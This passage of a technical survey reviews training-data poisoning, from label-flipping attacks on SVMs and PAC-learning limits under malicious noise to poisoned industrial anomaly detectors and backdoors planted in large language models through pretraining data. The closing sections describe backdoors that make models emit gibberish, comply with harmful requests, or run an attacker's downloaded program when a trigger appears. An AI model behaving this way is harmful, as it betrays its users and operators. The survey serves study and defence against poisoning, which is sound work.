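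Experiments on ten real data sets measured how many labels each strategy had to flip before the SVM was wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing. With an RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on every data set and at all three training sizes. With a linear kernel, it had little advantage. At 200 training samples, starting with the points furthest from the decision boundary took fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten data sets. An attacker facing a linear SVM could therefore do about as well by mislabelling the most obvious cases, with no optimization beyond training their own SVM.

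Some of the most alarming results in this comparison should be read with caution. On a forest-cover data set with 100 training samples, ALFA reduced an RBF SVM to guessing by flipping 1.4 percent of the labels. Random flips had the same effect at 2.5 percent, so that SVM was probably not much better than guessing to begin with. On a set of DNA sequences, the share of labels ALFA had to flip to reduce an RBF SVM to guessing rose with the size of the training set, from 11.6 percent of 100 labels to 17.0 percent of 200 and 19.2 percent of 300. Large training sets may therefore be considerably safer than these experiments suggest.

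### A kernel correction for flipped labels

The 2011 paper also proposed a defense. It assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability μ, independently of the others. The SVM learns from the products yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), and flipping one of the two labels reverses the sign of such a product, while flipping both leaves it unchanged. On average, then, wrong labels multiply the product for two different samples by

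(1 − 2μ)².

The product of a sample with itself stays the same, because yᵢ² is always 1. The defense trains the SVM on these expected values. If μ is 10 percent, it multiplies the products between different samples by 0.64. This penalizes large weights on any one sample, so the SVM spreads the weight over more samples and depends less on each label.

The assumption describes careless labellers, whereas an attacker chooses the labels that matter most. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the corrected SVM withstood random flips but that ALFA still badly degraded its performance, though they gave no figures for this test.

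Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, did publish figures. They set the correction's μ to match the true share of flipped labels, which a real defender would not know. On an artificial data set of 2,000 samples, with labels flipped far from the boundary, the final accuracy was:

| Labels flipped | Plain SVM | Corrected SVM | FLORAL |
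| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 76.8% |

The correction helped only at 15 percent, and only slightly. On film reviews from IMDB it never did better than the plain SVM.

Bal and colleagues' method, FLORAL, trains the SVM against an attacker who targets its most important support vectors, rather than assuming that labels are flipped at random. In each training round, it finds the samples with the largest weights αᵢ, flips the labels of some of them, and adjusts the SVM to compensate. The gain was large on the artificial data but small on the film reviews, where FLORAL reached 86.4 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels flipped, compared with 85.8 percent for the plain SVM.

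A defender could also change the loss function. The hinge loss of a misclassified sample grows without limit as the sample moves away from the boundary, so a single distant sample can strongly influence the trained classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues suggested studying losses that level off, such as the ramp loss, which apply the same principle as the robust estimates in ANTIDOTE. The training problem then takes longer to solve and may have many local solutions.

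### From one detector's weakness to a general recipe

Each earlier attack exploited a specific weakness in its target. Red herrings work because a conjunction learner keeps every token that its samples share, and chaff works because PCA follows variance. An attacker facing a new detector first had to understand it well enough to find such a weakness. Kloft and Laskov and the ANTIDOTE group had already computed optimal attacks, but each derivation applied to only one kind of detector.

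The attack on SVMs needs much less insight into the target. The attacker writes down the conditions that the trained model must satisfy, uses them to calculate how the model changes when a training sample moves, and moves the sample along the gradient of whatever loss he wants to increase on a validation set. If he cares only about certain samples, such as one competitor's requests, he can fill the validation set with those.

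Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the method to a broad family of learners whose solutions satisfy Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, and demonstrated it on SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. Xiao, Biggio, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked methods that select features for a malware detector. They made LASSO, a popular method, choose features almost at random by adding less than 5 percent poisoned samples. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, adapted the approach to learners trained by gradient descent, including neural networks.

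The two-level formulation became standard. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) still uses it to define poisoning, but adds that attackers are drawn to rules of thumb because these take less computation than solving the full problem. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave the 2012 paper its Test of Time award in 2022. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, although Newsome and colleagues had published their attacks on Polygraph in 2006.

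The attacks in the older papers were closer to ones that someone could carry out. Newsome and colleagues put their spurious features into a working exploit and ran the actual signature generator on it. The SVM attack produces a list of feature values, and an attacker still has to find an object that has those values. This is trivial for digits, because any list of 784 brightness values is an image, but it is much harder for network traffic. If the features are the byte frequencies that PAYL uses, they must add up to 1, and the bytes must form a request that the server will accept. If the features are three-byte strings, the attacker cannot add one without changing the strings that overlap it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov listed this inverse mapping, from features back to real data, as an open problem.

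The 2014 chapter suggests a way around this problem for evasion attacks, and the same method could also work for poisoning. The attacker works with a real object, such as a file or a request, and at each step changes it so that its features come as close as possible to the computed ones. Kloft and Laskov's attack lost about half its theoretical speed when they had to build real requests. The digit experiments don't show how much an SVM attack would lose in the same way. The loss might be greater, because the SVM attacker also needs each finished request to receive the wrong label.

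## How much malicious noise any learner can tolerate

By the late 1980s, theorists had shown that if an adversary controls a large enough share of the training examples, no learner can guarantee a given accuracy, however much data and computing time it has. This limits how much a better learner could help against the attacks described so far.

### Learning to a chosen error

The limit uses a definition of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An unknown rule labels examples, for instance as attacks or harmless flows. The learner receives labeled examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution and outputs its own rule. The error of this rule is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε.

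*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this with a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by searching every traveler for a while. The official might accept errors on 20 percent of travelers (ε = 0.2) and a 2 percent chance that the training period was too unusual to give a good rule (δ = 0.02).

If all labels are correct and there are *N* possible rules, any rule that fits

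m = (1/ε) · ln(N/δ)

random examples is good enough. A rule with an error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most δ/N. Even if nearly all *N* rules are bad, the chance that any of them fits every example is below δ.

This result covers the randomized red herring attack, because every copy of the worm draws its spurious features from the same distribution. With four essential tokens and 400 spurious ones, a conjunction signature can require any subset of 404 tokens, so *N* is 2^404. About 2,850 samples are enough for a miss rate of 10 percent with 99 percent confidence. The formula in *Paragraph* gives about 1,400 samples for the most damaging choice of *p*, so the general bound is only about twice as high. The result does not cover the dropped red herring attack, in which later copies come from a different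 distribution than the training samples.

### Random label noise

A single wrong label can leave no rule that fits all the examples. Angluin and Laird studied labels that are wrong at random, each with probability η. A rule whose true error is *d* then disagrees with a label with probability

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

As long as η is below one half, the true rule disagrees least often, so the learner can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. Noise narrows the gap between the true rule and a bad one to ε(1 − 2η), and the learner needs about

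2 · ln(2N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η))²

examples to detect it. In the signature example, that is about 159,000 samples if 20 percent of the labels are wrong and 1.4 million if 40 percent are. With enough data, a learner can therefore reach any accuracy at any noise rate below one half, though finding the best rule may take an impractical amount of computing.

### An adversary who supplies a share of the examples

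In 1985 Valiant introduced a much harsher model, now called malicious noise. Each example independently has probability β of coming from an adversary, who can choose any example and give it any label. He knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988 and published in full in 1993, proved that learning to error ε is then possible only if

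β < ε / (1 + ε).

The proof needs only two rules that disagree on a share ε of cases. In a simplified version, one request *x* makes up a share ε of the traffic. Rule A classifies *x* as an attack and rule B classifies it as harmless, but they agree on all other requests.

1. If A is true, honest examples show *x* as an attack with probability (1 − β)ε. The adversary always supplies *x* labeled as harmless, which adds such examples with probability β.
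2. If B is true, he always supplies *x* labeled as an attack.
3. When β = (1 − β)ε, the two labels for *x* are equally common in both cases. The rest of the data is also the same, so nothing in it indicates which rule is true.
4. Whichever label the learner chooses for *x*, it has an error of ε under one of the two rules.

Solving the equation in step 3 gives β = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary with a larger share can produce the same tie by supplying honest examples some of the time.

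The limit is about 9.1 percent for an error of 10 percent, and about 0.99 percent for an error of 1 percent. In the first case, the adversary supplies 100 of 1,100 examples, and *x* appears in 100 of the 1,000 honest ones. Collecting more data does not break the tie. An adversary who controls a share β of the examples can force an error of β/(1 − β), which is 5.3 percent for a share of 5 percent. Kloft and Laskov's limit on how far an attacker can shift a self-updating mean has the same form, because there too the pull of the honest examples balances the attacker's share.

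Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can come within a constant factor of the limit. If β is below ε/4, any rule that disagrees with at most ε/2 of a large enough sample is accurate enough, but finding one may require an exhaustive search. The learner needs more data as β approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if β is Δ below the limit, the required number of examples includes a term of order ε/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples that term.

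### Learning from normal traffic alone

An anomaly detector usually trains only on normal traffic, and for some rules this makes it far easier to poison. Kearns and Li proved that a learner that sees only positive examples of a conjunction over *n* features, and must succeed with high probability, cannot tolerate a share of ε/(n − 1) malicious examples.

Suppose every normal request contains one particular feature out of *n*, and the detector must learn which one. Most normal requests contain all *n* features, but a share ε of them lack one of the other n − 1, each equally often. The adversary sends requests that lack only the required feature, and these make up a share β of all requests. When β = (1 − β) · ε/(n − 1), all *n* features are missing equally often, and the detector cannot identify the required one. It can require all *n* features and reject a share ε of normal requests, or it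 can allow one to be missing and risk accepting attacks, since that feature may be the required one.

With 400 features and an error of 10 percent, the limit is 0.025 percent, or one example in 4,000. Training on both normal and attack examples can help a great deal. For rules that depend only on how many features are present, Kearns and Li gave an efficient learner that tolerates a share of malicious examples of order ε when it has both kinds, compared with ε/n when it has only one. But operators often choose an anomaly detector because they have no representative sample of future attacks.

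### Choosing which examples to replace

Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples the adversary controls. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999; journal version 2002) studied a stronger adversary, who sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. If *x* appears 100 times in 1,000 examples, this adversary needs to relabel only 50 of them to leave the two labels tied, because each replacement removes an honest example as well as adding a false one. A nasty adversary who controls a share β of the examples can therefore force an error of 2β.

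An attacker who adds packets to a busy network is closer to a malicious adversary, because he cannot remove other people's traffic. Label-flipping attacks on support vector machines are a form of nasty noise, because the attacker chooses to flip the labels that matter most.

These limits assume that the learner's rule always gives the same answer for the same example. A rule that flips a coin for *x* has an error of only ε/2, whichever label is right. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold for such rules, but this one does not. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, constructed a learner whose error under malicious noise approaches half of β/(1 − β), which earlier researchers had shown to be the best possible. Under nasty noise, the best error for a learner that must work with any distribution is 1.5β. These results give the following limits on the adversary's share:

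| Noise and target error | Fixed rule | Rule that may flip coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, 10% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Malicious, 1% | 0.99% | 1.96% |
| Nasty, 10% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Nasty, 1% | 0.5% | 0.67% |

Classifying *x* by coin flip would not help a filter's operator much, because the filter would let *x* through half the time if it is an attack and block it half the time if it is harmless.

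Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared the two noise models for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise under every distribution, they can convert it into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with an error higher by roughly β. For a single known distribution, the tolerable rates can differ by any factor, assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

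### Efficient algorithms for linear separators

A linear separator is a flat boundary like the one a linear support vector machine draws. A computer can find one quickly if all the labels are correct. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) summarizes the decades of work it took to do so under malicious noise. Without assumptions about the data, an efficient algorithm by Kearns and Li tolerates a share of malicious examples of order ε/d, where ε is the allowed error and *d* is the number of features. For 1,000 features and an error of 1 percent, that is roughly one example in 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

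*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013) presents an efficient algorithm that tolerates a share of malicious noise of order ε, the best possible up to a constant factor. The clean data must come from a log-concave distribution, one of a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the normal distribution.

Shen's algorithm tolerates a fixed share of bad examples for any target error. This does not contradict Kearns and Li, because Shen's assumptions about the data rule out their tie. Shen assumes that the clean examples form at most 64 equally common log-concave clusters, and that none lies too close to the true boundary. Nearly every example then has many clean neighbors at about the same distance from any candidate boundary, so a small number of bad examples cannot outweigh them. The algorithm first weights the examples to limit the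 variance in every direction, which reduces the influence of outliers. It then minimizes the hinge loss on the weighted data.

The fixed share is 1/2^32, or less than one example in four billion. Shen did little to optimize this number but acknowledged that the approach could not raise it close to one half. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, traces the low number to the weighting step, which checks only variance. An adversary can add points where small, distant groups of clean points already lie. The variance stays within bounds, but each added point pulls strongly on the boundary. A check based on fourth powers rather than squares detects this attack. Still higher powers can raise the tolerated share, but they take increasing amounts of computing time, and the share remains well below one half.

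Li also proved that a wide margin does not by itself remove the basic limit. Even with coin flips, an error of at least β/(2(1 − β)) remains if the data may contain about 1/β clusters, because one cluster can then be rare enough for the adversary to match. Shen prevents this by allowing at most 64 clusters. Web traffic probably offers less protection, since it includes many rare kinds of request.

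*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms whose error under nasty noise is close to 2β for many kinds of rules, including combinations of linear separators. Their filter looks for polynomials whose values on the training data are too large for the clean distribution, then removes the points responsible. To use it, the learner must at least be able to draw samples from that distribution. Klivans and colleagues cite strong evidence that without any assumption about the distribution, learning even a linear separator from noisy data is computationally hard. Needing to know the clean distribution in advance is awkward for a network operator, because an anomaly detector is supposed to learn a reliable description of clean traffic.

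### Winnow and the number of mistakes

Newsome and colleagues warned that designers of signature generators should expect the worst possible training data in the worst possible order. They suggested investigating Winnow, an algorithm that Littlestone introduced in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988) for problems with many irrelevant features. Winnow classifies each example as it arrives, then learns the correct answer. Littlestone proved a limit on its total number of mistakes that holds even if an adversary chooses the examples and their order.

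Winnow learns rules that require at least one of *k* features out of *n*. A worm signature requires all of its tokens, but it fits this form if the features are missing tokens, since a flow is harmless if it lacks at least one essential token. Applied this way, Winnow works as follows:

1. It gives each of the *n* tokens a weight of 1.
2. For each flow, it adds the weights of the missing tokens. If the total exceeds n/2, it classifies the flow as harmless, and otherwise as a worm.
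3. If it has blocked a harmless flow, it doubles the weight of every token missing from that flow.
4. If it has let a worm through, it sets the weight of every token missing from the worm to zero.

A worm never lacks an essential token, so step 4 never changes the essential weights. Every harmless flow that Winnow blocks lacks at least one essential token, so step 3 doubles at least one essential weight. No weight can exceed *n*, because Winnow doubles weights only when their total is at most n/2. Winnow therefore blocks at most k · log₂ n harmless flows.

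The sum of all the weights starts at *n*. Each blocked harmless flow adds at most n/2 to it, and each missed worm removes at least n/2. The sum cannot become negative, so the missed worms can outnumber the blocked harmless flows by at most two. The total number of mistakes is at most

2k · log₂ n + 2.

With four essential tokens and 400 spurious ones, Winnow's bound is 71 mistakes, of which at most 36 are missed worms. The dropped red herring attack forces a conjunction learner to miss 400 worms. In the outbreak model of Newsome and colleagues, 36 misses would mean about 35,000 infected hosts instead of 330,000. Winnow's bound is also fairly close to the minimum of about 27 mistakes that Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved for deterministic learners in the same example.

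Other linear methods can do much worse. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997), in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, showed that an adversary can force the Perceptron, an older linear classifier, to make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *n*.

Winnow achieves its low count by sometimes blocking legitimate traffic, and it needs feedback when it does. A server running TaintCheck could provide the correct labels. But if a decoy is wrongly labeled as a worm and lacks an essential token, step 4 can set that token's weight to zero, and later doubling cannot restore it. This version of Winnow therefore resists correctly labeled red herrings but not a poisoned suspicious pool.

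Littlestone also pointed out that the bound does not limit when the learner makes its mistakes. An adversary can repeat one familiar example indefinitely before sending something new. A worm's author could do the same and delay the learner's remaining mistakes until the main outbreak.

### What the limits mean for a detector

The Kearns and Li limit bounds how much malicious noise even the best possible learner can tolerate in the worst case. A particular detector may fail with far less noise, as Anagram did when Cretu and colleagues put a single attack into every time slice. It may also tolerate much more noise that nobody designed to mislead it, as Polygraph did with randomly chosen harmless flows.

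The limit also concerns overall error, which is a poor measure of security when attacks are rare. Cretu and colleagues tested the www1 host on traffic in which 99 of about 775,000 packets were attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would have had an error of only 0.013 percent. To guarantee an error of 0.01 percent, a learner could tolerate malicious noise in at most about 0.01 percent of its examples. In a recording of that size, that is 77 packets, which almost anyone could send.

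Kearns and Li avoided part of this problem by measuring the error on positive and negative examples separately, so a learner could not succeed by ignoring all attacks. It could still ignore rare attacks, since they add almost nothing to the error. A detector that catches 99 percent of attacks drawn at random may miss every copy of one exploit, and an intruder who finds that exploit can keep using it undetected.

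The proof also assumes that the learner has only the examples and their labels. A server running TaintCheck could break the tie by checking whether the disputed request *x* exploits its software, however many false labels the adversary has supplied.

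## What carried over to neural networks and large language models

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights, often millions or billions of them, in small steps that reduce the network's error on the training data. Citations and shared authors show how some attacks and defenses passed from the older detectors to neural networks. Others only resemble the earlier work, and later researchers may have had the idea independently.

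### Correctly labelled samples and hidden triggers

Misleading a neural network with correctly labelled samples is usually called clean-label poisoning. Work from 2020 and 2021 credits *Paragraph* or borrows its term "delusive", but the attacks themselves changed. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues made small changes to training images that brought the network's internal representation of them close to that of one chosen test image. A person would still label the altered images correctly, but the trained network tended to mislabel the test image. Kravchik and Shabtai point out that such an attack changes the answer for a specific item and leaves the classifier's overall performance intact. A red herring attack, by contrast, has to make a signature miss many later copies of a worm.

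A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The attacker puts the trigger into the training samples, as with a red herring, but then adds it to a later input to make the model misbehave, whereas a red herring is left out of later inputs. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor, as they miss a red herring, because the test data contain no inputs with the trigger.

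Dawn Song co-wrote *Polygraph*, *Paragraph*, and an early paper on backdoors in neural networks, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). The shared author does not prove that the earlier work led to the later paper.

### Running the training in reverse

The link is clearer for the two-level optimization behind the SVM attack. Biggio worked on that attack and on its 2017 extension to neural networks. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) applied the extension to attack detectors.

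The SVM attack relies on conditions that the trained model satisfies exactly. Kravchik and colleagues explain that this approach is impractical for a deep network, which has too many weights and usually satisfies such conditions only loosely. The extension, back-gradient optimization, starts from the final weights and undoes the training one step at a time. At each step it calculates how a small change in the poisoned sample would have changed the weights. The attacker adds up these effects to find which way to move the sample.

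Back-gradient optimization takes a lot of computing, and Kravchik and colleagues compared it with a much simpler method called interpolation. The attacker moves the poisoned data toward the planned attack in steps small enough to avoid an alarm, and lets the detector retrain after each one. This is essentially the gradual attack that researchers had used against self-updating detectors ten years earlier. Back-gradient optimization usually did better on artificial signals, but it had no advantage on data from a real water plant.

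### Slow poisoning of industrial detectors

An industrial control system reads sensors and operates pumps, valves and other equipment. If an attacker falsifies the sensor readings so that a full tank appears low, the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. In a study that cites ANTIDOTE, Kravchik and Shabtai tested an autoencoder meant to detect such false readings. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The detector learns to reconstruct normal readings accurately, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack.

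Equipment and processes change over time, so the detector retrained regularly on data that had raised no alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector but could falsify only one sensor's readings, and the controller received the same false values as the detector. The attacker also had to avoid causing false alarms on normal data.

The tests used ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant in Singapore that serves as a research testbed. Poisoning could not hide any of them at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai reduced the attacks, they could hide four, but small changes to the detector blocked all four. Modeling two more related signals was enough to stop three of them. The fourth had stayed below the alarm threshold even without poisoning, and halving the threshold stopped it.

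They concluded that such detectors were more robust than image classifiers. Physical laws tie the signals together, so a false water level should be inconsistent with the measured flow. They also suggested that a small network has too few weights for an attacker to change its response to one attack without also changing its response to normal data.

The follow-up later that year largely reversed the result. Kravchik and colleagues tested seven of the attacks and hid all of them from a detector that examined two readings at a time. When the detector examined 10 to 30 readings at a time, interpolation still hid six of the seven. Two of the successful attacks targeted a detector that modelled the same four signals as the one that had blocked them in the first study.

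The two studies are hard to compare directly. Nobody knew what the sensors would have shown without the recorded attacks, so for the follow-up the researchers recreated the attacks on normal data. They also changed how they scaled the signals and measured the size of an attack. The reversal shows how much a finding of robustness can depend on such choices.

They also tested defenses. Longer sequences usually forced the attacker to supply more poisoned samples, and reduced the detector's overall accuracy score by only 2 to 4 percent. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped, until it began to cause false alarms. On artificial signals, they combined two detectors with different sequence lengths and let either one raise the alarm. Hiding the larger of two test attacks from the combined detector took 62 poisoned samples, compared with eight and five when each detector ran alone.

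Unlike recorded data, a working plant reacts to poisoning, because its controllers try to correct what looks like a disturbance. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The attacker needed two additional models to predict how the plant would respond and when an attack would shut it down. All four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Three raised no alarm, and the fourth raised one only just before the shutdown.

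The 2022 study also tested attackers with less knowledge, using artificial signals. Poison computed for one training method often worked when the detector used another. In the published grid, the poison succeeded against the original method in 16 of 30 settings. Of those 16, it also succeeded in 13 against one alternative and in 9 against another. The text gives the last two rates as 40 and 28 percent, apparently because the 16 successes were counted twice. But poison made for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different kind of network. Poison that would work well against the kind of detector an attacker expects may therefore fail against another kind.

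### Voting with a guarantee

An attacker could swing the vote among the micro-models of Cretu and colleagues by putting one packet in each of enough time slices. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Levine and Feizi used a similar counting argument to prove a guarantee against poisoning for neural networks. Their method assigns each training sample to exactly one of many groups, based on the sample's content, and trains a separate network on each group. The networks vote on every new input.

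An added sample can affect only one network, and therefore only one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 networks label an image a dog and 30 label it a fish. Each vote that changes from dog to fish reduces the 40-vote lead by two, so it would take at least 20 added samples to produce a tie, whatever they contain.

Micro-models only clean the data for a final detector, whereas in the later method the vote is the final answer. Levine and Feizi relate their work to an older way of combining models and to a defense against evasion, so their method was probably not derived from micro-models, despite the similarity.

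The guarantee reduces accuracy because each network trains on only a small part of the data. It was also modest for harder images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it held for at least half the test images when an attacker added up to nine samples.

### Backdoors in current intrusion detectors

Recent papers on intrusion detectors still cite the 2012 SVM attack, but the attacks they describe often plant a backdoor rather than increase errors overall. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, attacked a neural network that classifies flows by more than 80 measurements, such as duration and packet rate. They poisoned as little as 0.001 percent of the training data, or ten flows in a million. The network then classified an attack flow as harmless if one measurement had a chosen value, while its accuracy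 on clean data barely changed. Timing measurements were the most effective triggers, and packet rates usually required more poisoned flows.

This takes less data than most of the older attacks, but the attacker must be able to do more than send traffic. He also has to get "harmless" labels on attack flows that contain the trigger, which is easier with a shared training set than with a detector whose operator checks the labels.

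To find the trigger, Spelter and colleagues changed one measurement at a time and recorded how often the network then classified attacks as harmless. Clean networks are also sensitive to some measurements, and in one test the poisoned measurement ranked only 21st. The researchers therefore trained a second network on a small trusted data set and compared the two. The poisoned measurement then ranked first when it was a packet rate or the flow's duration, and second when it was the total time between returning packets. An operator can use the result to remove suspicious flows from the training data or disable the parts of the network that respond to the trigger.

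Detectors that update themselves are still vulnerable to poison in the data they keep. Many have a replay buffer, a store of past data that they train on again so that they don't forget what they learned from it. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a poisoned sample in this buffer affects every later update. Keeping old data slowed the attack on a self-updating mean because that data was clean, but it also preserves any poison that gets in.

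### Two hundred and fifty documents

A large language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word rather than a string of bytes from a packet. In the first stage, called pretraining, it trains on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning on smaller, selected data then turns it into an assistant.

In pretraining, each text supplies both the examples and the correct answers. An attacker who gets a document into the collection controls both, and no longer has to arrange for a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a commonly used pretraining collection.

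In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need more poisoned data for larger models.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each of these eight combinations, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

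With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it saw over 20 times as much clean text.

A second set of experiments used an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and varying the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 percent made little difference. Putting many poisoned samples in the same training step made each less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behavior.

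The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for Meta's Llama 3.1. By that curve, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned samples when the fine-tuning data grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. They caution that other curves would fit the data too.

### Counts and percentages

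Many older results are percentages, which makes the new numbers look very small. The shares below are of tokens for the language models and of requests, messages or packets for the other systems.

| Target | Effect of the poisoning | Poisoned share | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-updating mean | Accepts a chosen exploit | 5.5–15.2% | Grows with traffic |
| Linear SVM, Enron email | Error rises from 3% to 24% | 3% | 124 messages |
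| Anagram with 100 micro-models | A repeated attack stays in the training data | 0.003% | About 65 packets |
| Language model, 600 million parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.0035% | 250 documents |
| Language model, 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% | 250 documents |

Anagram shows that a small fixed number of poisoned examples could already be enough in 2008. Whether an attacker needs a fixed number or a share of the data depends mainly on whether clean data counteract the poison. They do for the self-updating mean and in the proof by Kearns and Li, so an attacker there needs a large enough share. If a trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, no clean example contradicts what the model learns about it from the poison, however much clean text is added.

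This doesn't explain why 250 documents are enough and 100 are not. Extra clean text might still make a model forget the trigger, but Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may offset the forgetting because they need fewer examples to learn.

The percentage still matters when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text increased. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share:

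damage ≈ C · ε^a,

where ε is the share and *a* was not a whole number. This is surprising because a smooth learning problem should normally give a = 2, so that a hundredth of the poison does only a ten-thousandth of the damage.

Halder and colleagues found a simplified model that gives other exponents. Its data contain rare but very large values, and the learner limits how much any one example counts. A high limit keeps more information from rare clean examples but also gives poison more influence. In one version of this model, the exponent *a* is either 2/3 or 3/2, depending on how much data there is. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would reduce the damage to about 1/22 or 1/1,000, respectively. They offer the connection to real language models as a hypothesis.

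### Later training stages

The older detectors usually learned in one stage, or repeated the same stage with new data. A language model is trained in several stages, and clean data in the later ones might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training gradually weakened theirs. In a simple imitation of safety training, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same kind of training almost removed it from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic version of the full training process.

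Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Only the pretraining data contained poison. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the backdoor survived all three later stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Hu and colleagues gave the finished agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. For the largest model, the success rate was 92.7 percent when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur in a user's own request, but 10.5 percent when the trigger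 was a rare string of characters in other text that the agent read. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared.

The backdoor hardly showed before fine-tuning, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it the format, and the success rate with the file-path trigger rose to 92.0 percent. The next two stages barely changed that rate. Larger models were more vulnerable, with final rates of 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent from smallest to largest.

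The result also depended on how the poisoned documents presented the rule. Some showed sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, and others stated the connection between trigger and command in prose. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, prose gave the 92.7 percent, while sample conversations gave 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a supposed fact from the prose, which later training does not correct.

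These results limit how far the figure of 250 documents applies. At 0.1 percent, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of requests, in a single training run. Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents of the 2025 study. A similar amount of text was enough to make models produce gibberish straight after pretraining, but had little effect on what a finished agent did. The studies differ in both the behavior they targeted and the training after pretraining, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger with only 2,500 documents.

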